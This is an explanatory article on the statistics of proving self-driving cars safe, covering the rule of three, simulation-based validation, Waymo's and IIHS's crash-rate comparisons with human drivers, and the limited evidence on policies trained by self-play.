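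This is the *rule of three*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that its car is no deadlier than that, a company would need 3/0.0000000102 miles, or about 294 million, without a death. At the full-year 2025 rate of 1.10, reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, it would need about 272 million. One death raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

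Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, brought this argument into the debate about self-driving cars. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had by then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. They also asked two harder questions, and repeated all three for injuries and for crashes of any kind.

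| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for humans, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well.

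A much safer car needs fewer miles than the last row shows. Suppose a car kills at a fifth of the current human rate. Over 620 million miles, average human driving would lead to about 6.3 deaths and the car to about 1.3. Two deaths or fewer would be enough to show that the car was safer, and the car would have an 87% chance of that result. But 620 million miles is more than twice what Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

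### When the software changes

These calculations assume that the car stays the same while the miles add up. But companies keep changing their software, and after each change it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count as evidence.

Suppose a company drives four million miles a week and releases a new version every month. Each version then covers about 17 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three puts the death rate below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the national rate. Combining the miles from all versions gives a tighter bound but can hide a bad release. If the newest version were ten times as dangerous as its predecessors and had driven 10 million of the combined 271 million miles, the combined rate would be only a third higher than the rate for the earlier versions.

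Less serious crashes give an earlier warning. At Waymo's current rate, 17 million miles produce about 11 crashes with an injury. A version that doubled the rate would produce about 23. Engineers would probably notice the increase within a month, but only after more people had been hurt.

Safety evidence gathered before a change is harder to reuse for a learned driver than for a hand-written one. When engineers edit one rule in a hand-written program, they can often show which other parts the edit can't affect. Retraining a network can change its response in every situation, including ones the engineers weren't trying to fix. The small policy in *World Engine* became unstable when its developers trained it on a second round of failures.

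Waymo pools all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group to compare, and that researchers have long pooled data this way for technologies such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Waymo tests each new version before release and sets out the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses the pooled road record to check that process, not to approve new software. Most of the evidence about a newly released version therefore has to come from somewhere other than public roads, and much of it comes from simulation.

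### What simulated miles can add

Waymo simulates tens of billions of miles. By the rule of three, ten billion simulated miles without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate. But that bound would apply only to the simulated world. GIGAFLOW's figure of 17.5 years between incidents likewise describes only driving in its simulator.

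A crash rate for the road is a sum over all the situations a car can meet:

crash rate = sum of (how often the situation occurs per mile) × (probability of a crash in it)

A simulator can estimate the second factor if its traffic behaves like real traffic, but the first has to come from data about real roads. Importance sampling reduces the computation needed for the sum but still requires both factors.

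Finding failures doesn't require knowing either factor accurately, because one simulated crash in a plausible scene is enough to reveal a problem worth fixing. Comparing two versions is also easier than measuring either one, because some of the simulator's errors affect both equally. But the comparison can still be wrong if each version is safer in a different kind of scene. Suppose version A crashes in 0.1% of dangerous cut-ins and 2% of cases where a pedestrian steps out, and version B crashes in 0.2% and 0.5%. If the engineers assume 1,000 cut-ins and 100 such pedestrians per million miles, A has 3 crashes per million miles and B has 2.5. If real streets have only 30 such pedestrians per million miles, A has 1.6 and B has 2.15, so the company would release B even though A is safer.

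A benchmark can also give a higher score to a less safe driver, because it combines safety with other goals. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving model that scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. The humans scored a perfect 100 both for avoiding collisions and for keeping enough time to avoid one. The model scored 99.2 and 97.3 on those measures, but its overall score was higher because it made more progress, scoring 92.5 against 87.5.

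One Waymo study avoided the frequency problem by starting from real crashes, so nobody had to guess how common they were. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the method can't find crashes that only a robot would cause, because it starts from crashes that humans had.

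### Checking the simulator against the road

Engineers can test a simulator by replaying real events in it and comparing the results. *Sim2Val* (2025) did this with road tests of an end-to-end driving policy. For each selected event, such as an intersection, curve or stop, the researchers replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight seconds in simulation. They scored the real and simulated drives on measures such as how well the car kept to its lane and how close it came to other road users.

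The squared correlation between the overall simulated and real scores was 0.568 for 565 events at intersections and 0.515 for 715 events near long vehicles. So the simulated scores accounted for a little over half of the variance in the real scores. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that the simulated scores were right, because scores that were all exactly half the real ones would still correlate perfectly with them.

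*Sim2Val* therefore uses simulation to sharpen a measurement from the road instead of replacing it:

estimate = road average + β × (simulated average over many events − simulated average over the road-tested events)

β sets the weight given to the simulated results, and it is zero if simulation and road results are unrelated. If the road-tested events were unusually easy, the simulated scores show this and the formula corrects for it. With unlimited simulation, the method reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between simulated and road results. If that fraction is 0.568, the 565 intersection events would give as precise an estimate as about 1,300 road events without simulation.

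That saving is useful, but it is far smaller than the factor of thousands between the mileage of a test programme and the mileage in *Driving to Safety*. The method also needs real examples of whatever it measures, to check the simulator against. Engineers can collect hundreds of examples for ordinary intersections, but not for fatal crashes.

Conclusions from simulation also don't always hold on the road. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) looked for a way to predict how well a policy will drive from *offline metrics*, which score it on recorded data without letting it drive. In simulation, the best predictor was an error measure weighted by the policy's uncertainty, but in ordinary driving on real roads, the unweighted error in the policy's actions predicted better. The researchers also note that CARLA doesn't simulate brick roads or potholes, and that these had a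 major effect on the real car.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
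| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 7.8/n, or 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. The count may rise because it depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a crash as unknown when it can't get the report in time.

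Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, 271 million miles would lead to about 2.8 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the three expected deaths that the rule of three requires.

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Its researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

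Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities, but no plausible value would bring the human rate down to Waymo's. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where the reductions are at least as large.

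Other limits are harder to put a number on:

- The comparison covers surface streets only, so it gives no evidence about the freeways where California has since stopped Waymo's driverless cars.
- None of the cities gets much snow, and the human figures can't be adjusted for time of day.
- The human group includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Beating it shows that the cars improve on current traffic, but not that they drive better than a careful, sober person.
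- A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo. When a pickup fell from US Route 101 after another driver swerved around a stopped Waymo, nothing had touched the Waymo. Police data leave out untouched human-driven cars too, but a car that stops in odd places may benefit more from the rule.

Newer cars also tend to be safer than old ones, whoever drives them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

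Waymo does this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of it because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. A peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation funded by car insurers, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Some of these crashes are too minor for most people to report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one.

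Researchers found 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with the automation switched on, and judged 22% of them reportable. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years. Chance could plausibly have produced from about 49 to 82 crashes, which puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%.

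The reduction in crashes with injuries was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures differ partly because they cover different crashes, and probably also because they use different human comparison groups. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same parts of the city, while Teoh and colleagues used mileage data for the whole region, where many of the roads are quieter.

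Their method may also be slightly biased against Waymo. They counted every Waymo crash that a person ought to report, but the human figures include only reported crashes, and people leave about half of all crashes unreported. On the other hand, sorting the crashes depended on judgement, and the crash descriptions came from the companies. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's crash reports and on the mileage it chooses to publish.

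No other company in the study published its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't turn Cruise's 50 reportable crashes or Zoox's 10 into rates. The public crash rates therefore come from the company most willing to be measured, and we can't assume that other driverless cars are as safe. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow.

### What the record shows about training by crashing

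Waymo's crash figures are for a whole system, which combines reinforcement learning with large sets of driving data, several kinds of sensor, maps, runtime checks and remote staff who can respond to a car's requests for help. They show that a system with parts trained by crashing in simulation can be much safer than average human drivers, but not that this training is the reason.

In principle, Waymo could find out by giving half its cars a policy trained without reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning lowers injury crashes by 20%, so that one half of the fleet has 0.67 per million miles and the other 0.536. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence, each half would have to drive

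n = 6.18 × (0.67 + 0.536)/(0.67 − 0.536)² ≈ 415 million miles

The combined distance is about three times what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. Few companies would run such an experiment on the public anyway, so evidence about single ingredients will probably keep coming from simulators.

Other drivers' mistakes also make the comparison less clear. Understanding AI found that in 48 of the 78 serious crashes it reviewed, another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind. A better policy can prevent some of these by braking more predictably, but many would happen to any car that stops at a red light. As a car improves, other drivers cause a growing share of its crashes, so its total number of crashes becomes a less sensitive measure of the policy.

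### Self-play on real roads

Evidence from a real car whose policy learned mainly by self-play would bear more directly on the method, but very little exists. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked only in simulation. Wu and colleagues leave testing whether their TerraZero policies transfer to physical vehicles for future work. The Tartu researchers want to put their policy on their city's streets, but write in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that its collision and off-road rates "remain too high for real-world use". Huang and colleagues drove a real van with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but that policy practised among CARLA's traffic rather than copies of itself.

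In the closest published case, Xiaomi trained a policy called DriveRL from scratch with PPO, in scenes that start from recorded traffic. All the other vehicles follow rules or recordings in the standard version, while copies of the policy drive some of them in the self-play version. Xiaomi reports that it chose the self-play version for a small fleet in real traffic because rule-based and recorded cars don't respond the way real drivers do.

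*DriveZero* gives no mileage or crash rate for this fleet, so it shows only that a policy trained partly by self-play can drive real cars. The benchmark results also don't settle whether self-play made the policy safer. Self-play brought only a small gain on nuPlan, which the team attributes to the benchmark's rule-based traffic. The team therefore chose self-play for the road because of an argument that its main benchmark couldn't test.

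Even a modest test with published mileage would help. If a fleet drove 100,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its rate was below one crash per 33,000 miles. According to Waymo, police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022 involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, or about one per 300,000 miles. Showing that a self-play policy crashes no more often than that would take about 900,000 miles without a crash.
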